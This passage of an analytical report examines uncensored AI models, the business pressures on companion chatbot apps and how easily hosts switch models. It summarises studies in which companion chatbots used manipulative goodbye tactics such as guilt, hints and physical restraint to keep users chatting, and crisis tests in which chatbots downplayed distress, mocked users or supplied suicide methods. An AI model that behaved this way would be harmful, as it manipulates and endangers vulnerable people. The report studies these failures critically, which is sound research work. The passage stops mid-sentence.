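10a Labs also searched a public code-sharing site to see what people do with these models, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. Only 92 applications, or about 6 per cent, were for sexual roleplay or stories.

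10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This category covers software for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a description broad enough to include some lawful material. 10a Labs classed the rest as ambiguous because their functions could serve harmful or legitimate purposes.

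One model, in a single pass, produced the count of uncensored models and, apparently, the malicious share. Nobody checked a sample of its classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The study covers only one model-sharing site and one code site, and leaves out private projects and several large Chinese platforms, so the true number of altered models may be higher.

The counts measure uploads and code projects rather than use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (roughly equivalent to bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each. Many may have hardly any users, while a single commercial host can have millions. The 25 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of conversations with uncensored models are malicious. The small number of roleplay projects also doesn't mean that few people want uncensored roleplay, since many who do would use a commercial site instead.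 On OpenRouter, a roleplay interface is the second-largest public source of traffic to Venice Uncensored.

### Why removing one upload does little

Several people often handle an altered model before it reaches an application. A producer removes the refusals and uploads the result to a sharing site. Repackagers, mostly different people, compress it into smaller formats that run on ordinary computers and publish these under their own accounts. Other sites also host copies. If the sharing site deletes the producer's upload, the copies keep working, and anyone who has downloaded one can upload it again.

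10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each. The other originals average fewer than two, and some may have none. Deleting an original may therefore remove an obscure model from circulation, but probably not a popular one, where removal matters more.

When a company stops selling an altered model, the model may still be available. Community repackagers have published 73 copies of the model that Venice commissioned, so people could still download it elsewhere if Venice stopped selling it.

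Repackaging is the most concentrated stage of this chain, with three accounts making 52 per cent of all the copies. It may be even more concentrated than that, because the owner of one of the three claims to belong to the team behind the largest, and those two accounts together made 40 per cent. The altered models themselves come from more than 1,000 accounts, 61 per cent of which have published only one model, so closing a typical producer's account removes very little.

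Repackaging also seems to affect how widely people use a model. Among the applications 10a Labs found, 43 per cent mention one catalogue of ready-to-run models in their instructions, while 14 per cent mention downloading from the main sharing site. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as that catalogue matured and months before the surge in new altered models. This timing is consistent with developers using whatever is easiest to install, though it doesn't prove that the catalogue caused the growth.

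Closing the three accounts would still have drawbacks. One of them has repackaged more than 26,000 models, nearly all ordinary, so a ban would also hurt people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. The site could instead delete only the altered models. Closing the accounts would remove a large share of today's copies at once, but we can't tell from that share how soon others would replace them. About 1,000 other accounts already do the same work, and the largest has automated much of it.

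One of the three accounts disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had finished collecting data, along with its profile and models, including 936 copies of uncensored models. 10a Labs writes that copies of these models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Counting the copies available before and after the disappearance would be the best available test of whether action against repackagers works.

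### The case for and against

Many people want uncensored models for lawful reasons, most obviously adult fiction. Ordinary models and their filters also block content that isn't explicit. In *Gemini 2.5 pro bc this is getting too far*, a JanitorAI user complained to Google that Gemini's filter kept cutting off harmless stories and that some users had lost access without breaking the rules. In an older comparison by Dataconomy, Gemini refused to summarise the 2024 presidential race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, while ChatGPT, Claude and Venice all answered. These are single cases, and labs have since replaced the models involved, but such refusals understandably annoy people.

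Altered models have professional uses too. A program that sorts threatening messages or summarises evidence from a murder trial needs a model that won't refuse to process such material. Safety researchers can use altered models to find out what a model could help with if its refusals failed.

Voorhees makes a political argument for Venice in BitCourier's *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds* (2025). He compares its purpose to the separation of church and state, and argues that central powers have always tried to control the systems society depends on. If a few labs decide what most people may ask a machine, their mistakes and biases affect everyone. This is a good argument for having many models with different rules, but it is less clearly an argument for models with almost no rules.

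Privacy is a separate benefit, though hosts often sell it with uncensored models. Like Duck.ai, Venice passes prompts to closed models without the customer's identity, according to Venice's *Privacy*. For most of the open-weight models, Venice promises that nobody keeps the text after the reply. An ordinary open-weight model offers the same protection as an altered one, so customers who want only privacy don't need to give up the model's refusals. Small companion sites may offer no such protection. The Bureau found that Seewa AI told its users their conversations were encrypted and private, although its developer could read every one.

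The main objection to altered models is that the alteration removes too many refusals. Someone who wants explicit fiction doesn't need help with malware, but a model altered to refuse almost nothing may supply both. 10a Labs found 77 code projects that use either Venice's API or its commissioned model. Most look like chatbots, coding assistants and security tools, but at least one imitates a chatbot notorious for helping criminals. Strong privacy makes such misuse harder for both hosts and labs to catch.

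The harm also depends on how capable the altered models are. Venice's commissioned model is small, and its knowledge stops in April 2024, so a criminal might gain little from it. But altered versions of newer models now appear soon after the originals. Venice's catalogue listed an uncensored DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 22 November 2026, about ten weeks after DeepSeek announced its switch to the ordinary version. Each strong open-weight release makes it less plausible that uncensored models are too weak to matter.

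Hosts could meet much of the lawful demand with less risk. They could verify users' ages, filter out the worst material, and use a model that writes explicit fiction but still refuses to help with crime. These measures would cost some money and drive away some users, and they wouldn't affect people who run altered models on their own computers. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that "you don't eliminate demand" and that some users already teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards.

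## Do these businesses make chatbots less safe?

Companion apps behave less safely than most of the labs' own chatbots, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from the way they earn money. The usual argument is that a host's income depends on how long people stay and how attached they become, so it favours designs that prolong conversations and deepen attachment, and avoids checks that would lose it users. On this argument, its chatbot manipulates more people and fails more of them in a crisis as a result.

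There is some evidence for every step. Nearly all of it concerns companion apps, so coding tools and resellers may be quite different.

### Whether time and attachment pay

Hosts that sell advertising or in-app credits clearly earn more when people spend more time in the app. A host that charges a flat fee loses money on its heaviest users, so it benefits from attachment that keeps people subscribing, but not necessarily from long conversations.

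Small developers nonetheless describe engagement as the goal. Minh Luong of OpenCharacter told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the impetus is to "just maximise engagement". Seewa AI, which sells subscriptions, focuses on bringing users back. If a user hasn't replied for several days, the site automatically sends an email that refers to their last conversation. Noé Campo, the site's developer, gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The site's paywall also relies on attachment, since it appears only after users have designed a character.

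Developers also have a reason to avoid age checks. Rudolf Fancsiki thinks stronger checks drive users away, and the Bureau's findings fit that view. It reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites, and many only asked users to tick a box. Fancsiki's own app, AICHIKI, raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16, but an app probably loses far fewer users that way than by adding a real check, because anyone can lie about their age.

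Competition adds to the pressure. Dennis Colley of HereHaven told the Bureau he was "totally trying to capitalise" on Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, and he put his core users at "16 to 25, give or take". These are the opinions of four developers with small sites, and none of them gave a figure for how many users they would lose by checking ages.

### Selecting replies that keep people talking

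*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind the companion app Chai designed a chatbot to keep users engaged. A small open-weight model wrote several possible replies to each message. A second model scored them, and the user saw only the reply with the highest score. The company trained this second model on its users' past conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back.

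Chai then compared users who had the scorer with users who didn't. The scorer lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent. It also raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30 per cent in a trial with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

The chatbot in these trials was far weaker than today's, but the method works with any model that can write several replies to the same message. A host could even use it with a closed model, though it would have to pay for the replies it threw away. Irvine and colleagues did not measure safety, but their simplest scoring rule counts a reply as a success even if it gets an answer by annoying the user.

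### Manipulative goodbyes

People do reply to chatbots that annoy them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before saying goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app, and two people classified each of the 1,200 replies.

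The study found six tactics that chatbots used when users said goodbye. A chatbot might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, claim that it would suffer, press for an answer, ignore the goodbye, or describe physically holding the user back. On five of the six apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one tactic. The sixth app, Flourish, used none.

| App | Showed ads | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
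|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | No | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0 | 0% |

The two highest rates belong to apps with advertising, as the causal chain predicts. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it also showed ads and its owner had published a method for maximising engagement. Six apps are too few to settle the question, and the researchers accessed Chai and Flourish through APIs, which may not behave exactly as the apps do.

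To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Some participants got a polite farewell, and the others got one of five manipulative replies. All five replies kept people chatting longer. The most effective one hinted that there was more to come: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the polite farewell, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

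De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people who got a polite farewell wrote almost nothing more. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75 per cent said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

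The extra time is probably worth little to a host. In three other sets of chatbot conversations that the researchers examined, between 11.5 and 23 per cent of conversations included a goodbye. If companion apps have similar rates, and 37.4 per cent of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, 4 to 9 per cent of conversations contain such a reply. Even if each reply added 82 seconds, the average conversation would grow by no more than about seven seconds, which is tiny compared with the effect of Chai's scorer. The findings on goodbyes are therefore better evidence that these chatbots pressure people than that the pressure earns much money. Heavy users probably face more of this pressure, since more than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye.

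Customers don't reliably object to these tactics, either. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the same replies. Readers were much more inclined to give up the app when the chatbot begged the user to stay or grabbed them by the arm. But when it hinted that it had one more thing to say, which was the tactic that worked best, they were no more inclined to give up the app than after a neutral goodbye.

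De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the behaviour came from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody intended. The people who write the characters may also contribute. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,468 character descriptions on Character.AI, along with posts by its users. Romantic roleplay was one of two main uses, and many of the romantic characters had power over the user or violent tendencies. A character written as a possessive boyfriend will probably complain when the user leaves, whether or not this benefits the host.

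### How companion apps respond to a crisis

The most serious evidence concerns people at risk of suicide. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) compared six products, most of them under conditions close to ordinary use. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

An open-weight model played six users: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each appeared at two stages, first with passive thoughts of suicide and then with an explicit plan. The researchers tested eight chatbots through their public interfaces, including three Character.AI characters named Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader. They ran ten conversations of 20 turns for every combination of user, stage and chatbot, for a total of 960.

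GPT-5.4 then checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful ones ranged from playing down the user's distress to supplying suicide methods. A conversation with at least five harmful flags counted as sustained harm, and one reply could receive several flags. The table's last column covers only the three most serious behaviours: glorifying suicide, moving the user closer to it and supplying methods.

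| Chatbot | Conversations with sustained harm | Harmful flags per conversation | Gravest flags per conversation, planning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 17.4 | 3.7 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 15.9 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 | 1.3 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
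| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Whether a chatbot is offered by a lab or a third-party host does not reliably show how safe it is. Grok is a lab's own product, made by xAI, yet its rate of sustained harm was 65 per cent when users had passive thoughts of suicide and 100 per cent when they had a plan. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23 per cent to 10 per cent between the same two conditions.

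However, Grok failed somewhat differently from the companion apps. About two-thirds of its flags at the planning stage were for replacing professional help or other people. The most serious behaviours were only a fifth to a third as common on Grok as on the companion apps.

Chatbots could sound caring and still be unsafe. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85 per cent of conversations but still did sustained harm in almost as many. When the widow said she was about to act on her plan, Replika replied as though she were going to bed. Character.AI's Therapist mocked a man who had confided suicidal thoughts. In one conversation with Best Friend, a filter intervened only at the eighteenth turn, and the roleplay resumed on the next.

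Companion apps also pointed users towards help in only 5 per cent of conversations at the first stage and 18 per cent at the second, compared with 83 and 97 per cent for the labs' chatbots. Character.AI's ban on minors should have kept out two of the six simulated users, but the adults fared no better, and the widow received more harmful replies at the planning stage than any other simulated user.

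The validation of the scoring covered the definitions of the behaviours, which six experts reviewed, but not GPT-5.4's labels. GPT-5.4 might also score GPT-5.5 leniently, since both are OpenAI models. Two of the six experts disagreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour flagged most often on every companion app at the planning stage. Dropping that category would lower the scores but not close the gap. GPT-5.4 found at least one of the three most serious behaviours in 71 per cent of the companion apps' planning-stage conversations.

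Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) found a similar pattern in a broader survey, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*. They put 5,000 difficult questions to characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Talkie. The questions covered subjects such as fraud, hate speech and dangerous information. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.7 per cent for a set of general-purpose models.

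Some of those answers may be harmless in context. As Wei and colleagues point out, fiction with only inoffensive characters would be dull, and a villain's ordinary dialogue can count as unsafe. They excluded adult content from characters meant to produce it, but made no similar exception for other kinds of fiction. But working instructions for a fraud are just as useful to a criminal when a fictional character gives them.

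### The model, the role and the host's instructions

A host may simply have chosen a weaker model. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models without the host, using a test called CompanionEval. The researchers gave ten models the same set of companion roles in 1,300 settings. A simulated user pushed each model towards a particular harm, such as manipulation, verbal abuse or encouragement of self-harm, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the model gave in. They repeated the test with conversations of one, three, five and seven turns.

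| Model | Weights | Unsafe after 1 turn | Unsafe after 7 turns | Average of all four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 1.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 3.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | 2.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open | 3.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Open | 2.6% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | 9.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
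| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 12.0% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 16.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Closed | 23.2% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 23.0% | 57.9% | 43.2% |

The choice of model matters much more than whether its weights are open. The worst model failed about eleven times as often as the best, while the average failure rate was 19 per cent for the five open-weight models and 22 per cent for the five closed ones. A host that prefers open weights can still pick a fairly safe model, provided nobody has removed its refusals.

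Across the ten models, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8 per cent after one turn to 28.1 per cent after seven. Only 16 per cent of the unsafe seven-turn conversations had an unsafe first reply, so single-question tests probably miss many failures. Even the safest models had trouble with harms specific to relationships. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, failed 27 per cent of the settings on infidelity. But the simulated user was trying to cause failures, so ordinary conversations should go wrong less often.

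CompanionEval doesn't compare models with and without a role, but Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) did in *Persistent Personas?*. They gave seven models the roles of fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. At the start of a conversation, a model in character was more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same model without a role, and also more likely to refuse a harmless one. Over more than 100 exchanges, the models gradually slipped out of character and became about as safe as they were without a role.

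That seems to contradict CompanionEval, where longer conversations were more dangerous. The difference is probably due to what the user was doing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues filled the conversation with interview questions or everyday tasks before making a harmful request, whereas CompanionEval's user kept pushing towards harm. Long conversations may be risky mainly when the user, or the story, keeps moving in that direction.

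Instructions can have a stronger effect than a role. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes HumaneBench, which tested 15 models in 800 realistic situations. Most were acceptable by default, and most improved when instructed to protect the user's wellbeing. Two-thirds became harmful when instructed to disregard it. ForkLog names four that held up: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

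These were models from late 2025. Few hosts would write a prompt this blunt, and one that told the model to be affectionate and keep the conversation going might do less damage. The result still matters for a lab that sells access to its model, because a model that behaves well by default may not do so on a host's service.

A lab's system prompt can also make its own chatbot worse. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT had started ending its answers with teasing hooks. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a forum post, describes a test in which several GPT-5 models were asked how to rake a yard, without a system prompt. None of the 450 answers contained a hook, though the same question often produced one on the ChatGPT site. The hooks had also appeared in several models on the site at once and disappeared within days. A change to ChatGPT's system prompt is the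 most likely explanation, though the post's evidence is indirect.

Retraining a model for roleplay may also make it less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) trained a small Llama 3 model to play characters. The model's roleplay score rose from 21.5 to 27.6, while its average score on three safety tests fell from 95.1 to 83.3 out of 100. A host trying to improve its product in this way could make the model less safe without intending to.

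### An experiment that could separate the causes

Character.AI and Replika differ from ChatGPT in several ways. They may use weaker models, retrain them, write riskier system prompts or build weaker filters. Liao, Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes with their data. Wei and colleagues compared the platforms with other general-purpose models, not with the original versions of the models the platforms run.

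Different products attract different users, so simulated tests that give every product the same user make a fair comparison but leave out part of the real risk. People probably bring more intimate and distressing subjects to a companion than to a coding tool, so the same rate of bad replies could do more harm coming from a companion. Users also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users complaining of both too much sexual content and too little.

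A host could separate most of these effects by testing eight versions of its own chatbot. The versions would cover every combination of two models (its current one and a strong recent one), two prompts (its usual system prompt and a plain description of the same character), and engagement features, such as a reply scorer, switched on or off. Running 120 simulated conversations per version would give 960 in total, the same as in the crisis study. Each comparison would be between two groups of 480 conversations, enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points if the conversations were independent. Outsiders can't run this test alone, because they don't have the host's prompt or, in many cases, its model.

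Even that would not show whether the business model is the cause. To test this, a host would have to randomly assign new users to a flat subscription, credits or advertising, then tune each group's chatbot for the income that group produced. After some months, researchers could compare how often the three chatbots manipulated people, and how lonely or dependent their users had become. Chai's trials show that a large host has enough users. The study would need to screen out people in crisis and stop early if one group was clearly suffering. Researchers could instead compare the same characters before and after a host changes how it charges, which would be cheaper but provide weaker evidence.

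### Benefits and safer hosts

Companions also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that companions relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. As part of that research, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The companion belonged to the researchers, who weren't selling subscriptions, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on commercial pressure. But a week is too short to show whether people become dependent.

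Kieserman and colleagues cite other studies in which chatbots helped people practise social skills and explore their sexuality. Common Sense Media, which advises parents, said in a review of Character.AI that the benefits depend heavily on how people use a companion and how vulnerable they are, and that the risks are greater for teenagers. The Bureau reported that in a survey by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, 17 per cent of British adults aged 18 to 24 said they had felt dependent on an AI companion.

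Hosts that want to reduce the harm and keep the benefits can choose a safer model and use a filter that targets the relevant harms. Liao, Li and colleagues trained a small filter on the failures that CompanionEval had exposed. It scored 68 out of 100 at sorting safe replies from 13 kinds of harm, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 37 with the same policy. The test favoured the new filter because the test examples came from the same source as the filter's training data. The filter also did better than the model it was built from on two sets of real companion conversations, though by less on one.

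Flourish has gone furthest in making safety part of its product. It presents itself as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy" and is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. None of its 200 goodbyes was manipulative, so a companion can let people leave. But it was also the only one of the six apps that offered no paid extras at the time, and the researchers' data from it cover only 20,810 conversations in a year. Flourish has not yet shown that such a restrained companion can pay for itself at the scale of Character.AI or Talkie.

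## How easily can a host change models?

A host that changes models has to connect its product to the new model, adjust its prompts and repeat its tests. The new model may also do the job less well, and users may miss the old model's manner even if the new one is just as capable. Most of these problems look minor for roleplay hosts, but a coding tool can lose much more by switching.

### Connecting to another model

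Connecting to a new model is usually the easy part of switching. Demirer and colleagues point out that without an aggregator, a host that wants several models has to connect to each supplier separately, keep track of different price structures and cope with each supplier's delays and outages. OpenRouter, an aggregator, removes most of this work. It also lets a host choose a fallback model in advance and set when requests go to it. If a lab cut off such a host, the host's users might be chatting with another model within seconds.

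The new connection may be slower. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling the same open-weight models and found that, in about 14 per cent of cases, a seller took more than five times as long to start replying as the fastest one.

Switching models takes more work for a coding tool than for a companion app. Coding tools let the model run commands, such as searching or editing files, and the new model has to write each command in exactly the right format. It must also handle long inputs, since programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. A companion app mostly exchanges plain text, so fewer things can break when the model changes.

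### Adjusting prompts and repeating tests

A system prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. An instruction to be affectionate, for example, could make one model warm and another cloying. When a host changes models, it has to try out conversations, rewrite the prompt and check that its filters still catch what they should.

The computing for these tests is cheap. A test as large as the crisis study by Liao, Lim and colleagues would have 960 conversations of 20 turns. If messages were as long as those in the earlier cost example, each conversation would use 78,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, which cost about 21 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5 without caching. The whole test would cost about $200, or a little over $500 if the same model also played the user and graded every reply. Someone would then have to read the failures and fix the prompt, which would probably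 cost more than the tokens.

A large host can easily afford this, but $500 is five months' revenue for a site like Seewa AI. A small host is more likely to switch after trying a few chats. Switching is then cheap partly because the host has skipped the safety tests, so the easiest switches may also be the riskiest.

Some customers seem to put off the work of switching models. Demirer and colleagues found that demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored better on benchmarks and was priced nearly the same. They take this as a sign that the models differ in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Some customers may also not have tested their prompts on the new model yet.

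### Users who want the old model back

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users becoming attached to a model's manner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That is still several hundred thousand people, and it understates how many would have liked to keep the model, because most users no longer had access to it.

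OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o through its API after the change in August 2025, so other hosts could continue to offer it. The number of ChatGPT users who followed the model to another host is unknown. The protests show that some people care intensely about a model's manner, but they are poor evidence of how many users a typical host would lose by changing models.

A companion host may risk less by changing models than OpenAI did. Its users are attached partly to a character, and the host can send that character's description and the chat history to the new model. On a site like JanitorAI, someone who dislikes one replacement can try another without leaving.

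A host could measure this attachment directly by moving a random group of users to a new model while keeping their characters and histories the same. It could then compare the share of those users still chatting a month later with the share among users who stayed on the old model.

### Where roleplay traffic has gone

On OpenRouter, roleplay shifted towards open-weight models within months. Aubakirova and colleagues found that closed models handled about 70 per cent of roleplay tokens in May 2025 but 42 per cent that autumn. Over the same period, the share handled by open-weight models from outside China rose from 22 to 43 per cent, and the share handled by Chinese ones rose from 8 to about 15 per cent. Some of this change may come from new users who chose open-weight models rather than existing users who switched.

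Roleplay also made up about 52 per cent of all open-weight use, while programming made up 15–20 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplayers like open-weight models because the models have fewer content restrictions, but lower prices could explain the preference just as well. They couldn't test their explanation because they had only metadata and category labels, which Google's text classifier had assigned from the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25 per cent of prompts. The classifier labelled 15.4 per cent of roleplay tokens as adult content and nearly 60 per cent as roleplaying games, though games can be explicit too.

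The estimate that roleplay made up 52 per cent of open-weight tokens is only approximate. If open-weight models handled a third of OpenRouter's tokens, their roleplay alone was 17 per cent of all tokens. Adding roleplay on closed models brings the total to about 30 per cent, but Demirer and colleagues put it at roughly 15 per cent. One likely reason is that Aubakirova and colleagues exclude requests that fit no category from most of their analyses, which raises the share of every remaining category.

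Open-weight models' share has grown much larger since. In a snapshot from June 2026, they handled 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens that went to named models classed as open or closed, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. That figure covers all uses, so it doesn't show whether closed models' share of roleplay kept falling. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Most of the popular Chinese models have open weights, but not all.

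Individual models can gain or lose traffic quickly. In the first week of December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed Amazon's Ergo at 2.5 trillion tokens within days of its release. Tencent's Hy4 flash, about a month old, lost 65 per cent of its weekly traffic. Customers who move that fast must find it easy to switch, although some were probably just trying out a new model.

### How far to trust one aggregator

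Nearly all these figures come from OpenRouter, whose customers can change models more easily than most. Demirer and colleagues describe its typical customer as a young company building an app. The data mostly leave out large companies that buy directly from a lab and people who run models on their own computers. Character.AI and Talkie, two of the largest companion apps, don't depend on an aggregator for their models either. So OpenRouter's data probably make switching look easier than it is for the average host.

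A second aggregator has seen a similar shift. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026, their first majority there. But Vercel's customers are developers who have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so this is not an independent check.

OpenRouter is also only one part of the market. Demirer and colleagues put its 2025 traffic at over 100 trillion tokens, while Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, processed 100 trillion in the second quarter alone. So if one large roleplay site changed its default model, models' shares of roleplay traffic on OpenRouter could shift noticeably while the wider market stayed the same.

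Token counts give more weight to applications that send long requests. A coding tool that sends 20,000 tokens with every request counts for far more than a companion app that sends 4,000, even if the app has more users. The rise of open-weight models to 69.1 per cent could therefore come largely from programming tools that run for hours, with little change in which models people chat with.

### Why using one model doesn't mean being stuck with it

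Most firms don't use several models at once (what economists call multihoming), though one might expect them to if switching were easy. Demirer and colleagues studied firms that bought models through Azure. In mid-2025, slightly more than half used a single model in a given month, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Most of the firms that used several still sent over 90 per cent of their traffic to one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting with the others.

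These figures are weak evidence of how hard it would be to change models. A firm that has found a model it likes has no reason to split its traffic, even if it could move everything in an afternoon. Using two models also means maintaining two sets of prompts, so a firm may prefer to use one at a time and switch when something better appears.

The data also come from Azure, where OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones during the study. A firm that used several was therefore often choosing between models from the same lab. If it also bought Claude from Amazon, the Azure data would not include that purchase.

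Customers seem to switch models when new ones are released. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of its tokens, and none of them existed in February. When GPT-4o arrived on Azure in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular older models began to drop immediately.

Switching between labs may be less common than switching between one lab's models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. This affects a lab's leverage over a host, because a host that the lab has cut off can't switch to that lab's next model.

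### How customers respond to prices

Price elasticity is another way to gauge how readily customers switch models. An elasticity of 1 means that use rises by about 1 per cent when the price falls by 1 per cent, so total spending stays the same. If customers could switch freely and saw the models as equivalent, even a small price cut should attract a lot of traffic.

The estimates range from nearly zero to more than five. They come from the two studies of 2025 OpenRouter data, Lisk's (2026) statistical model of weekly use, OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The two figures for GPT-5.6 models are calculated here from the changes OpenRouter reported.

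| Source | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different open-weight models, ignoring most differences in quality | 0.55 |
| Lisk | Competing models, week by week | 0.78 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different sellers of the same open-weight model | 1.08–1.11 |
| OpenRouter | GPT-5.6 Luna before and during a 90% price cut | About 1.14 |
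| OpenRouter | GPT-5.6 Terra before and during a 60% price cut | About 1.9 |
| EconoTimes | All paid use of OpenRouter in 2026 | 5.5, falling to 1.2 |

The lowest estimate comes from Aubakirova and colleagues, who found that a price 10 per cent lower went with 0.5–0.7 per cent more use. That is an elasticity of 0.05–0.07, about a tenth of the 0.55 reported by Demirer and colleagues, though the 0.5–0.7 per cent figure is easy to mistake for a similar result.

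Both numbers are too low as measures of how customers respond to a price change, because better models tend to cost more. Suppose an excellent model costs five times as much as a mediocre one and attracts just as much traffic. A chart of the two would suggest that price doesn't matter, even if half the excellent model's customers would leave after a price rise.

Comparing sellers of the same model largely solves this problem. Demirer and colleagues used more than 32,000 daily observations of open-weight models and found an elasticity just above 1. Their strictest estimate, 1.11, has a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter also chooses the seller for many customers, partly by price, so some of the response comes from its software rather than anyone's decision.

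Even a price elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low, because the sellers offer the same model weights. A seller that charges 10 per cent less gets only about 12 per cent more traffic, although moving to it requires little more than a change of settings. Customers may care about speed and reliability, or may not check prices every day, so their weak response to prices doesn't prove that switching is hard.

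### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed its prices so sharply that the effect was easy to see. OpenRouter customers got 50 per cent off two new models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent. For the rest of the discount period, OpenRouter customers paid 10 per cent of the original price for Luna and 40 per cent for Terra.

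OpenAI attributed its GPT-5.6 list-price cuts to more efficient systems. The cuts came only three weeks after the models launched, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. For a change this large, elasticity is the power to which the fall in price must be raised to give the rise in use. Luna's price fell to a tenth, so the elasticity e satisfies:

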